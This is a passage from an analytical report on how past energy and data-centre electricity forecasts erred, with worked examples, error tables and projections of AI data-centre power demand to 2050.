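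A later group of scenarios did worse, although it was much larger. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) discusses a review of more than 80 British scenarios from 2000 to 2009. British energy demand fell from the equivalent of 147 million tonnes of oil in 2002 to 116 million in 2022, or by about 1.2 per cent a year. Only one scenario came close to the 2022 level, and in some demand rose. Many also included coal power stations that would capture their carbon dioxide and store it underground by 2022. Britain has built none, and it no longer generates electricity from coal. Renewable energy grew more than tenfold, faster than in most of the scenarios.

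Gharde and colleagues asked ten energy and climate researchers why the scenarios had been so narrow. Several said that government departments had commissioned much of the work and shaped its assumptions before the modelling began. One called carbon capture mainly a way of delaying regulation. Another said it had been reasonable to expect carbon capture to succeed, since oil companies had used the components for years, but was "absolutely certain" that modellers were now too optimistic about removing carbon dioxide from the air. These are the recollections of a small group, and Gharde and colleagues are based at the Tyndall Centre, which produced the one scenario that came close, but the direction of the errors is still hard to explain by chance.

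Writing more scenarios does little good if they all share the same assumptions. UKERC (2014), Britain's energy research centre, found that futures in which the country met its climate goals dominated its own scenarios. Trutnevyte and colleagues recommend including failures, such as a long recession or a failed policy, and drawing on several organisations with different views. In 1982 a team at SRI, an American research institute, even included a future it considered implausible, in which a preacher in the American West persuades the nation to live more simply.

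Nobody can properly score a set of scenarios that has no probabilities attached. A set that ranges from no electricity use to a hundred times today's level will always contain the outcome, but it helps no one. Reviewers can check whether a set contained what happened, as Trutnevyte and colleagues did, but they cannot tell whether its writers showed good judgement or were merely cautious. A planner in 2005 with 80 scenarios also had no way of knowing which to believe.

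### Plans that need no accurate forecast

Planners can also try to depend less on the forecast. Craig and colleagues give the example of computer companies that began to assemble each machine only after a customer had ordered it, so they no longer had to guess how many of each model they would sell. A utility has to build power stations before customers need the electricity, but it can build in smaller stages and wait for more information between them.

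Suppose a utility will need 1,000 megawatts of new capacity over the next 15 years if demand is high, but only 250 if it is low. It can start one 1,000-megawatt plant now for $2,000 million, or build 250-megawatt plants for $600 million each as demand requires. Four small plants would cost $2,400 million, 20 per cent more than the large one. The utility could also start the large plant, stop after spending $800 million if demand is clearly low by then, and build one small plant instead. These figures are invented and exclude fuel and interest.

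| Plan | Cost if demand is high ($ million) | Cost if demand is low ($ million) | Most the utility could overspend ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large plant, always finished | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| One large plant, with an option to stop | 2,000 | 1,400 | 800 |
| Small plants as needed | 2,400 | 600 | 400 |

The last column compares each plan with the cheapest one for the same level of demand. If demand is low, for instance, the finished large plant costs $1,400 million more than a single small one. A planner who wants to limit the worst mistake would choose the small plants, whatever the chance of high demand. The small plants also cost less on average unless that chance is above 78 per cent, or above 67 per cent with the option to stop.

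The option is worth $600 million when demand is low, but only if the utility uses it. The Washington agency gave up four of its five reactors too late to avoid default. An option to stop is worth most before heavy spending starts, but that is also when the evidence about demand is weakest.

#### Testing a plan against many futures

When demand could take more than two levels, the planner can look for the level at which her decision would change. Three small plants cost $1,800 million and four cost $2,400 million, so the large plant is cheaper only if the utility needs more than 750 megawatts. She therefore has to judge only whether demand will exceed 750 megawatts, rather than forecast it exactly.

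Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method that extends this idea to problems with many uncertainties. The planner uses a computer to calculate how a proposed plan would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of growth, prices and policies. She then looks for what the failures have in common. If the plan fails mainly when demand is low and interest rates are high, she can change it to cope with those conditions and run the test again. The aim is a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

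A stricter approach, robust optimisation, is a search for the cheapest system that still works at every value of the uncertain inputs. *Detail or uncertainty?* (Yliruka, Moret and Shah, 2022) describes a study that applied a version of it to New York State's power system. Allowing for uncertain demand and limited supplies of wind turbines and solar panels led to more total capacity than planning from a single forecast, with more offshore wind farms and fewer onshore. The extra capacity protects against bad outcomes, but customers pay for it even if none occurs. The calculation also took at least 887 times as long as with a single forecast.

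Building in small stages also has a drawback, because large plants are often cheaper per unit of output. If each small plant in the example cost $800 million instead of $600 million, four would cost $3,200 million. With equal chances of high and low demand, the average cost of the small plants would then be $2,000 million, the same as that of the large plant. Utilities that ordered big reactors were counting on such savings, and if demand had kept doubling every ten years, building small plants would have cost more.

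Waiting can also lead to shortages. A utility that builds in stages needs each stage to be ready before demand arrives, which is difficult if demand can rise faster than the utility can build. At the original prices and equal odds, shortages costing $1,000 million in the high-demand case would cancel the advantage of the small plants. Some projects, such as railway tunnels, cannot be divided into stages because they are of no use until complete.

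Testing a plan against thousands of futures does not help with a break that nobody thought to include. If British planners had been able to use RAND's method in 1982, with the assumptions of their day, they could have tested many combinations of growth and fuel prices without testing a privatised electricity industry. Building in stages still gives some protection, because the utility responds to actual demand and does not need to have foreseen why it changed.

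## Earlier forecasts of electricity use by computers and data centres

Few forecasters have tried to predict computers' electricity use 25 years ahead. Most looked 5 to 15 years ahead, because computing equipment changes quickly and market analysts forecast its sales only a few years out. These forecasts are still the closest precedent for today's projections of AI power demand, because they also required estimates of how much computing people would want and how much electricity it would use.

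### The internet and half of the grid

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used 290 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year, about 8 per cent of American electricity. Including computers and chips with no internet connection, they put the total at about 13 per cent. They also thought it "reasonable to project" that half of the grid would power the digital economy within ten years. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the email argument that followed.

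Mills had multiplied the number of each kind of machine by its power and its hours of use. For example, he counted 33,000 mainframe computers running the websites of large internet companies, and assumed that each one used 250 kilowatts, including cooling, all year round:

33,000 × 250 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 72 TWh.

Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, checked these assumptions for Berkeley Lab. Half of the 250 kilowatts was for the computer itself, which was nearly as much as the laboratory's new supercomputer drew with its 600 or so processors. The IBM mainframe that Mills cited had a maximum rated power of 6.4 kilowatts. Electronic equipment usually draws a third to a half of its rated power, so Koomey and colleagues assumed 3.2 kilowatts, multiplied by four to allow for attached equipment, and added half as much again for cooling:

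3.2 × 4 × 1.5 = 19.2 kilowatts.

| Equipment | Mills (TWh a year) | Berkeley Lab (TWh a year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts each, not 250 |
| Other web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Mills counted websites, and one server can host many |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Electricity per minute of calls |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts each, not 1,000 |
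| Home computers | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts, and 7 hours a week online, not 12 |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | Power in use, not rated power |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kilowatt-hours per computer, not 1,500 |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

The corrections cut the estimate of the internet's share of American electricity from 8 per cent to about 1 per cent. Some of the new figures were guesses, such as five websites per server, and Koomey and colleagues called their results preliminary. A fuller inventory the next year supported them. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, Koomey (2000) reports that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3 per cent of the country's electricity, including the power needed to manufacture the equipment, compared with the 13 per cent Mills had claimed.

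Mills told Congress that his figure was a ballpark estimate and that official statistics missed much of the equipment. He was partly right about the statistics, which put most telecommunications equipment in a category called "other". But Koomey replied that nearly two-thirds of that category was an accounting adjustment unrelated to computers. He also noted that electricity sales had grown by 2.1 per cent a year since 1995, while internet use soared, down from 2.6 per cent in the previous decade. This evidence is weaker than the power measurements, because growth in other uses of electricity could have slowed.

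The forecast that computing would use half of the grid's electricity failed by a wide margin. If computing had started at 13 per cent, as Mills claimed, and all other uses had stayed constant, total electricity use would have had to rise by 74 per cent in ten years, or 5.7 per cent a year, for computing to reach half. Electricity sales grew by about 2 per cent a year in the early 2000s and hardly at all after 2007. Data centres used about 2 per cent of American electricity in 2010, according to Koomey's *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010*. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that the share was still only 4.7 per cent in 2024, after several years of growth in AI.

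Huber and Mills had argued that demand for computing was growing much faster than efficiency. They cited the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months, the same false figure that encouraged companies to lay too much fibre. Mills's sponsor, an offshoot of the coal group Western Fuels Association, also had an interest in high numbers. Even so, Bryce, writing in Interactive Week, found the 8 per cent figure in reports by investment banks, in natural gas companies' projections and in a campaign speech by George W. Bush.

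### The 2007 projection for American data centres

The dispute led to the first peer-reviewed measurements of electricity use in data centres, according to Koomey (2008). Congress later asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to study the subject. The resulting *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) estimated that data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006, more than twice as much as in 2000.

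EPA (2007) forecast the electricity use of data centres by multiplying the number of servers, disk drives and network ports by the electricity each one used, and then by an overhead factor for cooling and power supply. The agency explains that it looked only five years ahead because forecasts of equipment sales went no further.

Berkeley Lab later estimated that American data centres used 70 TWh in 2014, only 4 per cent more than in 2010, which implies about 68 TWh in 2011. The table compares the 2011 figure with the five scenarios in the EPA study.

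| Scenario | Use in 2011 (TWh) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trends continue | 125 | 1.8 |
| Current efficiency trends continue | 107 | 1.6 |
| Better operation of existing equipment | 84 | 1.2 |
| Best practice | 47 | 0.7 |
| State of the art | 33 | 0.5 |

Brown and colleagues expected the second scenario unless governments and companies did more to save energy. Its annual growth rate was too high by about 9 percentage points over the five years from 2006. They offered the last three scenarios as estimates of possible savings, not as predictions.

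Computerworld reports that Koomey attributed the difference mainly to data centres installing fewer servers than market analysts had forecast, not to efficiency, although actual use did fall between two of the efficiency scenarios. The 2009 recession probably cut server sales. But growth in the number of servers had already begun to slow by early 2007, months before the EPA study came out, according to Koomey's *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (2011). The warning to Congress therefore probably explains little of the error.

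### Andrae and Edler's scenarios for 2030

Andrae and Edler (2015), two researchers at the technology company Huawei, published best, expected and worst global scenarios up to 2030 in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*. In the expected scenario, data centres use 2,967 TWh in 2030, or 7.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. Across the three scenarios, the share ranges from 3 to 13 per cent. They expected data centre traffic to grow by about 25 per cent a year, too fast for efficiency gains to offset.

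The paper's most dramatic figure, 51 per cent of the world's electricity, covers phones and other devices, communication networks and manufacturing as well as data centres. Andrae and Edler predicted this share if the efficiency of networks and data centres improved too little. Andrae has since lowered his predictions, but DatacenterDynamics reports that people still quote the old ones out of context.

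The expected scenario now looks far too high. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. Their use would have to grow by 44 per cent a year to reach the scenario's 2,967 TWh by 2030. It grew by 17 per cent in 2025, a year of heavy investment in AI (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). The best scenario may prove about right, since the IEA's central projection is that data centres will use around 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030.

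Global forecasts are difficult to score because researchers disagree about past use. *How much energy do data centers use?* draws on a review of 258 estimates and describes only two research groups' global models as credible. For 2020, one group's figure was 196 TWh and the other's was 400 TWh. The IEA's figure for 2024 is 415 TWh, according to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026). Growth from 2020 to 2024 was therefore 21 per cent a year if measured from the lower 2020 figure, and 1 per cent a year if measured from the higher one.

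### Why electricity use barely rose from 2010 to 2018

Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, classify Andrae and Edler's method as extrapolation, which typically projects electricity use from the volume of data. Traffic turned out to be a poor guide to electricity use. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, modelled the world's data centres in detail from their equipment. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, summarises their results: from 2010 to 2018, traffic rose 11-fold and storage capacity 26-fold, but electricity use rose only about 6 per cent, from 194 to 205 TWh.

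An accounting identity helps to explain this:

electricity = computing work × energy per unit of work × facility overhead.

Facility overhead is a building's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A value of 2 means that cooling and power supply take as much electricity as the computers. This definition separates the quantities that a forecaster has to estimate, equipment use and overhead, but it predicts nothing by itself.

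Masanet and colleagues measured computing work by the number of "compute instances", the virtual machines that share physical servers. These multiplied by 6.5, while overhead fell by 25 per cent. For electricity to rise by only 6 per cent, the equipment's energy per instance must have fallen by 78 per cent:

6.5 × 0.217 × 0.75 = 1.06.

Without any of these savings, data centres would have used about 1,260 TWh in 2018. The largest saving came from using servers more fully. The number of servers rose by only 30 per cent, so each one handled about five times as many instances, while the equipment's electricity use per server hardly changed. Many companies moved their work from their own server rooms, where machines were idle most of the time, to large cloud data centres.

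Expressed as annual rates, computing work grew by 26 per cent a year and energy per unit of work, including overhead, fell by 20 per cent:

1.264 × 0.797 = 1.007, or growth of 0.7 per cent a year.

The two rates almost cancelled out, so a misjudgement of either one would have caused a large error in the forecast. If energy per unit had fallen by 10 per cent a year instead of 20, electricity use would have grown 2.8-fold in eight years. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) reports that nine recent projections for American data centres in 2030 range from 235 to more than 1,000 TWh. This sensitivity may help to explain the wide range.

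Masanet and colleagues wrote that available efficiency measures could hold electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of computing work, if companies and governments kept pursuing them. At the earlier growth rate, work would double in about three years, so this outlook extended only to about 2021. The Bren School's *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date* adds that the team warned governments and the industry against complacency.

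### How the offset weakened

The next table compares the world from 2010 to 2018 with the United States from 2018 to 2024. It counts servers instead of computing work, and shows electricity per server, calculated from the other figures. Because the two columns cover different places, only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Factor by which each quantity changed | World, 2010–2018 | United States, 2018–2024 |
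|---|---|---|
| Number of servers | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Equipment's electricity use per server | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Facility overhead | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Total electricity use | 1.06 | 2.5 |

All three factors contributed to the change. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres had 16.3 million servers in 2018 and 30.9 million in 2024. Almost none of the 2018 servers had accelerators, the chips that do most AI calculations, but 4.2 million of the 2024 servers did. Servers with accelerators draw much more power.

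Savings from reducing overhead were also running out. In the United States, the average ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, and it cannot fall below 1. Eliminating overhead would cut electricity use by 31 per cent, but growth at the 2024 rate of 14 per cent a year would cancel that saving in less than three years. Moving work out of underused server rooms is also a saving that a company can make only once.

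The energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to IEA findings reported by Enlit, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. If the tenfold fall applied to everything they did and overhead stayed the same, they did about 15 times as much work as the year before. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) cites new uses such as AI agents, which carry out long tasks and need far more computing than a short written answer. The IEA calculates that the electricity data centres use today could generate more simple text than all the world's adults could read in a year, so a forecaster who counted only that kind of use would have expected very little growth.

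### Forecasts of flat use that proved too low

Berkeley Lab's researchers updated their estimates of electricity use by American data centres in 2016, after several years of little growth. Their main forecast, reported in Koomey's *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years*, was that use would rise from 70 TWh in 2014 to 73 TWh in 2020. They expected server shipments to keep growing by 3 per cent a year.

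Shehabi and colleagues found that the trend changed in 2017, when the number of servers began to rise and AI servers became numerous enough to affect the total. Electricity use reached 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. In each year from 2018 to 2020, it was higher than in any of the 2016 scenarios.

The 2016 forecast at first looked more accurate than it was, because its starting figure was too high. It put use in 2014 at 70 TWh, but Shehabi and colleagues now estimate about 58 TWh. One reason for the overestimate is that the 2016 team extended an old trend in the power of the largest servers, which gave figures higher than those of any server built since. The forecast implied about 72 TWh for 2018, which was only 5 per cent too low. But the team had expected use to grow by 4 per cent in six years, and it grew by 31 per cent in four. If the estimate for 2011 was too high by the same proportion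 as the one for 2014, the error ratio of the 2007 projection rises from 1.6 to about 1.9.

The 2016 forecast stopped at 2020. Extending it to 2024 gives about 75 TWh, but the latest estimate for that year is 192 TWh. The error ratio is 0.39, or nearly −12 percentage points a year over eight years.

AI does not explain all of this error. The number of ordinary servers, those without accelerators, also rose from about 16 million in 2018 to nearly 27 million in 2024, although a few of these run AI as well. Owners also kept ordinary servers longer, for an average of 5.7 years by 2023, up from 4.4 years before 2020. If the rate of purchases stayed the same, that change alone would eventually increase the number in use by about 30 per cent.

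Researchers at the same laboratory used much the same method in 2007 and 2016, and several of them worked on both studies. The 2007 forecast was far too high and the 2016 forecast was too low, so neither the method nor the institution had a constant bias. Both forecasts relied on recent trends in equipment sales, which then changed. Shehabi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Counting equipment gives good estimates of current use, and signed orders make the next year or two fairly predictable, but beyond that forecasters have to guess what companies will buy.

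The figures for actual use are also estimates, because nobody meters all American data centres together. Smith and colleagues' figure of 192 TWh for 2024 is at the low end of the range the laboratory projected for that year in December 2024. They also lowered their estimates for earlier years slightly, mainly because their data now showed fewer AI chip shipments in 2023 and 2024.

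## Projections of AI data centres and their power to 2050

Most current projections of data-centre electricity use stop in 2030 or 2035. Among the main ones, only the EIA's outlook for the United States reaches 2050. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) projects that servers in American data centres will use 818 TWh in 2050 in its High Electricity Demand case, 84 per cent more than in its baseline. *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026), also from the EIA, gives a range of 446 to 818 TWh across all the agency's cases. These figures exclude cooling.

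The IEA projected in April 2026 that the world's data centres would use about 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. In its 2025 high case, they would use about 4.4 per cent of the world's electricity in 2035, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. For electricity as a whole, the IEA projects as far as 2050 and expects use to nearly double, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*.

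American grid planners mostly forecast peak demand in gigawatts (GW), because they must meet the highest load of the year. Utilities expect national peak demand to grow by 166 GW by 2030, about 15 times New York City's peak, according to RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, has preliminary scenarios for 2032 as high as 368 GW and a more conservative forecast of 111 GW that excludes many planned large loads, according to Blockport's *Texas tells data centers to pay for grid upgrades*. The Texas record for peak demand, set in 2023, is 85.5 GW. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an independent research organisation, gives a range for American data centres with a high end more than twice the low end, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports.

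| Source and date | Quantity | Target year | Horizon (years) | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA, 2026 | American servers, without cooling | 2050 | 24 | 446–818 TWh | Economic model with assumed server growth |
| IEA, 2025, in PV Tech | World data centres | 2035 | 10 | Up to 4.4% of all electricity | Scenarios |
| IEA, 2026 | World data centres | 2030 | 4 | About 950 TWh | Model of equipment and its use |
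| ERCOT, 2026, in Blockport | Texas peak demand, all uses | 2032 | 6 | 111–368 GW | With and without planned large loads |
| American utilities, in RMI | Growth in national peak, all uses | 2030 | About 5 | 166 GW | Sum of utilities' forecasts |
| EPRI, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | American data centres | 2030 | About 5 | Top over twice the bottom | Scenarios |

ERCOT's highest figure for 2032, only six years ahead, is 3.3 times its lowest, while the EIA's highest figure for 2050 is 1.8 times its lowest. The EIA's range is narrower because it varied a few assumptions about servers, while ERCOT's high scenario includes projects that may never be built. The narrower range does not mean that 2050 is easier to predict than 2032. The EIA's lowest figure is also about the same as its baseline, so its range includes no case in which data centres grow much more slowly than the baseline.

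The EIA now calls its baseline "Counterfactual" instead of "Reference" and warns readers not to regard it as the most likely case. Both the name and the warning are fair for a model run that assumes laws stay fixed, but they will make the projection harder to score in 2050.

### How forecasters build the projections

Many utilities start from their interconnection queues, the lists of projects that have applied to connect to the grid. They estimate how many projects will go ahead, how late they will be and how much of the requested power they will use. According to RMI, large loads due to open in ERCOT between 2022 and 2024 came about 220 days late on average, and data centres ended up drawing about half of the power they had requested. From this experience, ERCOT adjusted its forecast by moving contracted projects back 180 days and halving their load. The adjusted forecast includes only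 37 per cent of the power requested for 2030. This backtest is useful but short, and the allowances may not suit the much larger AI sites now in the queue.

PJM counts a project due within three years only if it has a firm commitment, such as a service agreement. It discounts later projects without signs of progress, such as control of a site.

*Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate method at Georgia Power. The utility assigns probabilities to each project's location, timing and size, simulates the whole list thousands of times, and takes the middle result. The spread of results depends on whether the projects can fail together. Suppose 100 projects of equal size each have a 50 per cent chance of going ahead. If their outcomes are independent, between 40 and 60 will almost always go ahead. If they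 all depend on the same boom in AI, the number could be close to zero or close to 100.

Even a finished data centre may use less power than its owner requested. Bessasparis and colleagues report that peak demand at data centres served by the Californian utility PG&E averages about 67 per cent of their nominal capacity. In another utility's territory, they found that average use exceeded 80 per cent of peak use at fewer than half of the data centres. If a 100-megawatt project peaked at 67 megawatts and its average use was 80 per cent of that peak, it would draw 54 megawatts on average. Many planners assume 90 megawatts, 1.7 times as much.

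A second method multiplies expected shipments of AI chips by the power each one needs, including its share of the server and cooling, and subtracts the power of chips that owners retire. In an invented example, ten million chips a year at 1.5 kilowatts each add 15 GW a year, and the total settles at 75 GW if every chip lasts five years. Chip supply limits growth over the next few years in a way that queues do not, but nobody has factory plans for 2040. The consultancy Grid Strategies estimates that utilities may have overstated the growth of data-centre load by 25 GW in their forecasts for 2030, and RMI cites this estimate among several analyses that use measures such as chip supply.

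Other forecasters extend the trend in training compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI model. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that it had grown four- to fivefold a year for leading models. Dividing that growth by the improvement in calculations per unit of electricity gives the growth in power for the largest training runs. This method leaves out the computing used to run finished models for users, which is much of what data centres do. It also fails quickly as the horizon lengthens, because fourfold growth a year for 25 years would multiply training compute by about a million billion, and no plausible gain in efficiency would make it possible to supply the electricity.

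The EIA uses an economic model that links energy supply, demand, prices and growth, but it assumes that the number of AI servers grows exponentially until at least 2040, and until 2050 in the high case. Like the supply ceilings that Keepin found in the IIASA study, this assumption seems to determine most of the model's result for servers.

The cases also differ in their assumptions about efficiency. In the baseline, the average power draw of servers falls by an extra 10 per cent every three years after 2040. Three such cuts leave

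0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

of the original draw. Without them the baseline would reach about 610 TWh instead of 446, so a single assumption about the 2040s explains roughly half of the distance between the EIA's two cases.

### How duplicate requests inflate a forecast

Developers often do not know which utility can connect them first, so some apply to several and later withdraw the applications that move slowly or become expensive, a practice known as queue shopping. If a developer applies to four utilities for one 1-gigawatt data centre, the project adds 4 GW to a national total of the queues. If each utility counts only half of the request, the project still adds 2 GW, twice what the developer will build. Each utility should count a quarter, but none can see the applications its neighbours have received.

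AEP Ohio, a utility whose peak demand is typically 10.5 GW, had requests from data centre developers for 30 GW. In 2025 the state's regulator approved stricter terms. Developers now have to show that they can pay for their projects, pay for grid studies without a refund, and pay an exit fee if they break their contracts. For 12 years they must also pay for 85 per cent of the electricity they requested, whether or not they use it. Requests fell to 13 GW, Bessasparis and colleagues report.

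Developers signed contracts for even less, only 5.6 GW under the new terms by RMI's count, on top of 12.2 GW already under contract. A planner who had counted the full 30 GW would have overestimated the new contracts more than fivefold, although more may follow.

It is unclear how many of the 17 gigawatts that left the queue were duplicates. Some developers probably had no money or no customer. Others may have moved sound projects to a state with easier terms, in which case the load will appear on another utility's grid. Planners had also counted only part of the queue in their forecasts before the rules changed, and RMI reports that AEP Ohio's forecast of its total demand in 2030 fell by only about a third.

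Larger queues elsewhere have not yet gone through such a filter. Georgia Power's list shrank by 6 GW in one quarter of 2025, but by May 2026 it exceeded 68 GW, about four times the utility's record demand. More than 60 GW had no binding commitment. In Texas, requests to ERCOT reached about 474 GW, roughly 90 per cent of them from data centres, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott's data center moratorium stirs mixed reactions in Texas*. Blockport puts the data-centre capacity under construction in the state at about 6.5 GW, or 1.5 per cent of what data centres had requested.

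Pennsylvania has passed a law that lets its regulator see contracts between utilities and large customers and compare them with those of other states. This addresses double counting more directly than a fee does, because a rich developer can afford four sets of fees.

### An error range for 2050

Most of the long forecasts of American energy use and British road traffic described earlier missed by between 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points of growth a year. Applying errors of 1 to 2.5 points to the EIA's baseline gives a first idea of how far it could miss. The projection starts from 2025, so the example uses 25 years. For an error of 1 point:

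446 × e^(0.01 × 25) = 446 × 1.284 = 573 TWh, and 446 ÷ 1.284 = 347 TWh.

| Growth-rate error (points a year) | Factor either way | Around the baseline of 446 TWh | Around the high case of 818 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.28 | 347–573 | 637–1,050 |
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 307–649 | 562–1,190 |
| 2.0 | 1.65 | 271–735 | 496–1,349 |
| 2.5 | 1.87 | 239–833 | 438–1,528 |

In the EIA's high case, growth is 2.4 percentage points a year above the baseline, which equals the error in Dupree and West's 1972 forecast. A planner who treats the high case of 818 TWh as the extreme allows for an error no larger than one an official forecast has already made for total US energy use. If growth fell short of the baseline by the same amount, servers would use about 240 TWh.

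These ranges have no stated probability, and they come from a small number of forecasts that shared the same history.

### Why the true spread may be wider

Energy use and road traffic were large and mature when forecasters made those errors. Data centres' demand for power is newer and growing much faster, so forecasters have to judge when that growth will slow.

The EIA says servers used 7 per cent of commercial electricity in 2025, or roughly 100 TWh. Their use would have to grow by about 6 per cent a year to reach 446 TWh in 2050, and by about 9 per cent a year to reach 818 TWh. Electricity use by all American data centres grew by 14 per cent in 2024. If servers' use grew at that rate, it would pass 446 TWh around 2036 and 818 TWh around 2041. By 2050 it would be about 2,650 TWh, nearly two-thirds of all the electricity sold in the United States in 2025. Growth will almost certainly slow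 before then, and the 2050 total depends heavily on when it does. The next table starts from 100 TWh and assumes growth of 14 per cent a year until the slowdown and 3 per cent afterwards.

| Fast growth ends in | Servers' use in 2050 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 348 |
| 2035 | 578 |
| 2040 | 959 |

Each five-year delay raises the result by two-thirds. As with Tanner's saturation level for car ownership, early data are little help in choosing among the three paths, because the paths are identical until 2030.

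The starting figure is uncertain too. Berkeley Lab's estimates imply that computing equipment in American data centres used about 132 TWh in 2024, well above the EIA's figure for servers in 2025. Disk drives and network equipment account for part of the gap. If the rest is an error in the EIA's figure, but its projected growth rates are right, its projection for 2050 will be too low by the same proportion.

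The 2007 and 2016 forecasts of data-centre electricity use misjudged annual growth by far more than 2.5 percentage points, in opposite directions. Errors of that size rarely last for 25 years, since growth that fast either slows or runs into a limit. But an error of even 5 points a year would widen the range around the EIA's baseline to 128 to 1,557 TWh. Recent projections for American data centres in 2030, only four years away, differ more than fourfold.

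### The case for expecting too much capacity

Bessasparis and colleagues compare the present with the 1970s, when utilities overbuilt. They think better chips and cooling, or a slump in AI investment, could flatten demand as abruptly as the oil shocks did. Bessasparis also wrote the article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that draws the same lesson from the Washington reactors, so the two works count as one opinion.

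The fibre boom is a closer parallel because investors are again paying for capacity before they know how much customers will use. Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026, to more than $700 billion. A company can cancel orders for next year's chips far more easily than a utility can abandon a half-built power station.

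The EIA has also raised its projections in response to recent growth. In 2026 it projected faster growth in electricity demand than it had in 2025, largely because of data-centre servers, according to Synapse Energy Economics' *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy*. The agency made a similar upward revision in 2001, after the boom of the late 1990s, and its projections became less accurate.

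Many planned data centres are already late. RMI cites a finding by the bank JP Morgan that more than 60 per cent of the capacity due in 2027 was not yet under construction. The research firm Sightline Climate tracked 777 projects and estimated that up to half of those due by the end of 2026 might miss that date. These figures are good evidence that forecasts for 2027 are too high. They are weaker evidence of low demand, because a shortage of transformers or grid connections can also delay projects, and technology companies were still raising their spending plans.

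### The case for expecting too little

AT&T's forecasters judged the mobile phone market of 2000 by the bulky phones of 1981, and official agencies repeatedly projected that solar installations would level off. Forecasters who estimate demand for computing from how people use AI today may be making the same mistake.

AI agents are quickly getting better at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real paid projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in November 2026. If companies can hand whole projects to software, their demand for computing will depend on how much work they want done rather than on how many questions their staff can type.

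The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use by 2030 and considers faster growth unlikely because of equipment shortages. After 2030, it thinks electricity use could be higher than projected, because manufacturers are investing to remove those shortages and energy-intensive uses of AI are spreading.

The highest rate of economic growth in any of the EIA's published cases is 2.2 per cent a year, the same as the average since 2000, so none of them includes faster growth from AI. The agency says it is developing ways to model much higher and lower growth.

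Electricity use does not rise in fixed proportion to AI's capability, because the energy needed for each task keeps falling fast and companies automate work only when the result is worth more than it costs. People who cite mobile phones and solar panels as precedents are choosing two of the most successful products of the past half-century. The Picturephone also had enthusiastic users in its trials, but it failed commercially.

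### Which reading the evidence favours

The likely error in a forecast to 2050 depends largely on what AI data centres are compared with. An error factor of 1.3 to 1.9 is reasonable if they resemble a mature energy use, but a factor of 100 in either direction has precedents if they resemble a new telephone service. They seem to fall between the two. Data centres used 4.7 per cent of American electricity in 2024, so growing about 21-fold would bring them to the whole country's consumption that year. An underestimate as large as AT&T's mobile forecast, which was 110 times too low, is therefore hardly possible. A collapse to almost nothing, as with the Picturephone, is also unlikely because the industry already has so many paying customers.

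The two readings can both be right, because they mostly concern different dates. The evidence of duplicate requests, late construction and unused connections applies to the next five years and makes the utilities' total for 2030 look too high. The argument based on advances in AI applies mainly to the 2030s and 2040s, when the EIA's baseline assumes that growth falls to less than half its recent rate. The British road forecast of 1968 was a fifth too high after 12 years and exact after 24. A utility could likewise have too much capacity in 2030 and too little in 2045, though the evidence for a surplus in 2030 is much stronger than the evidence for a shortage in 2045.

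### What could break the trend

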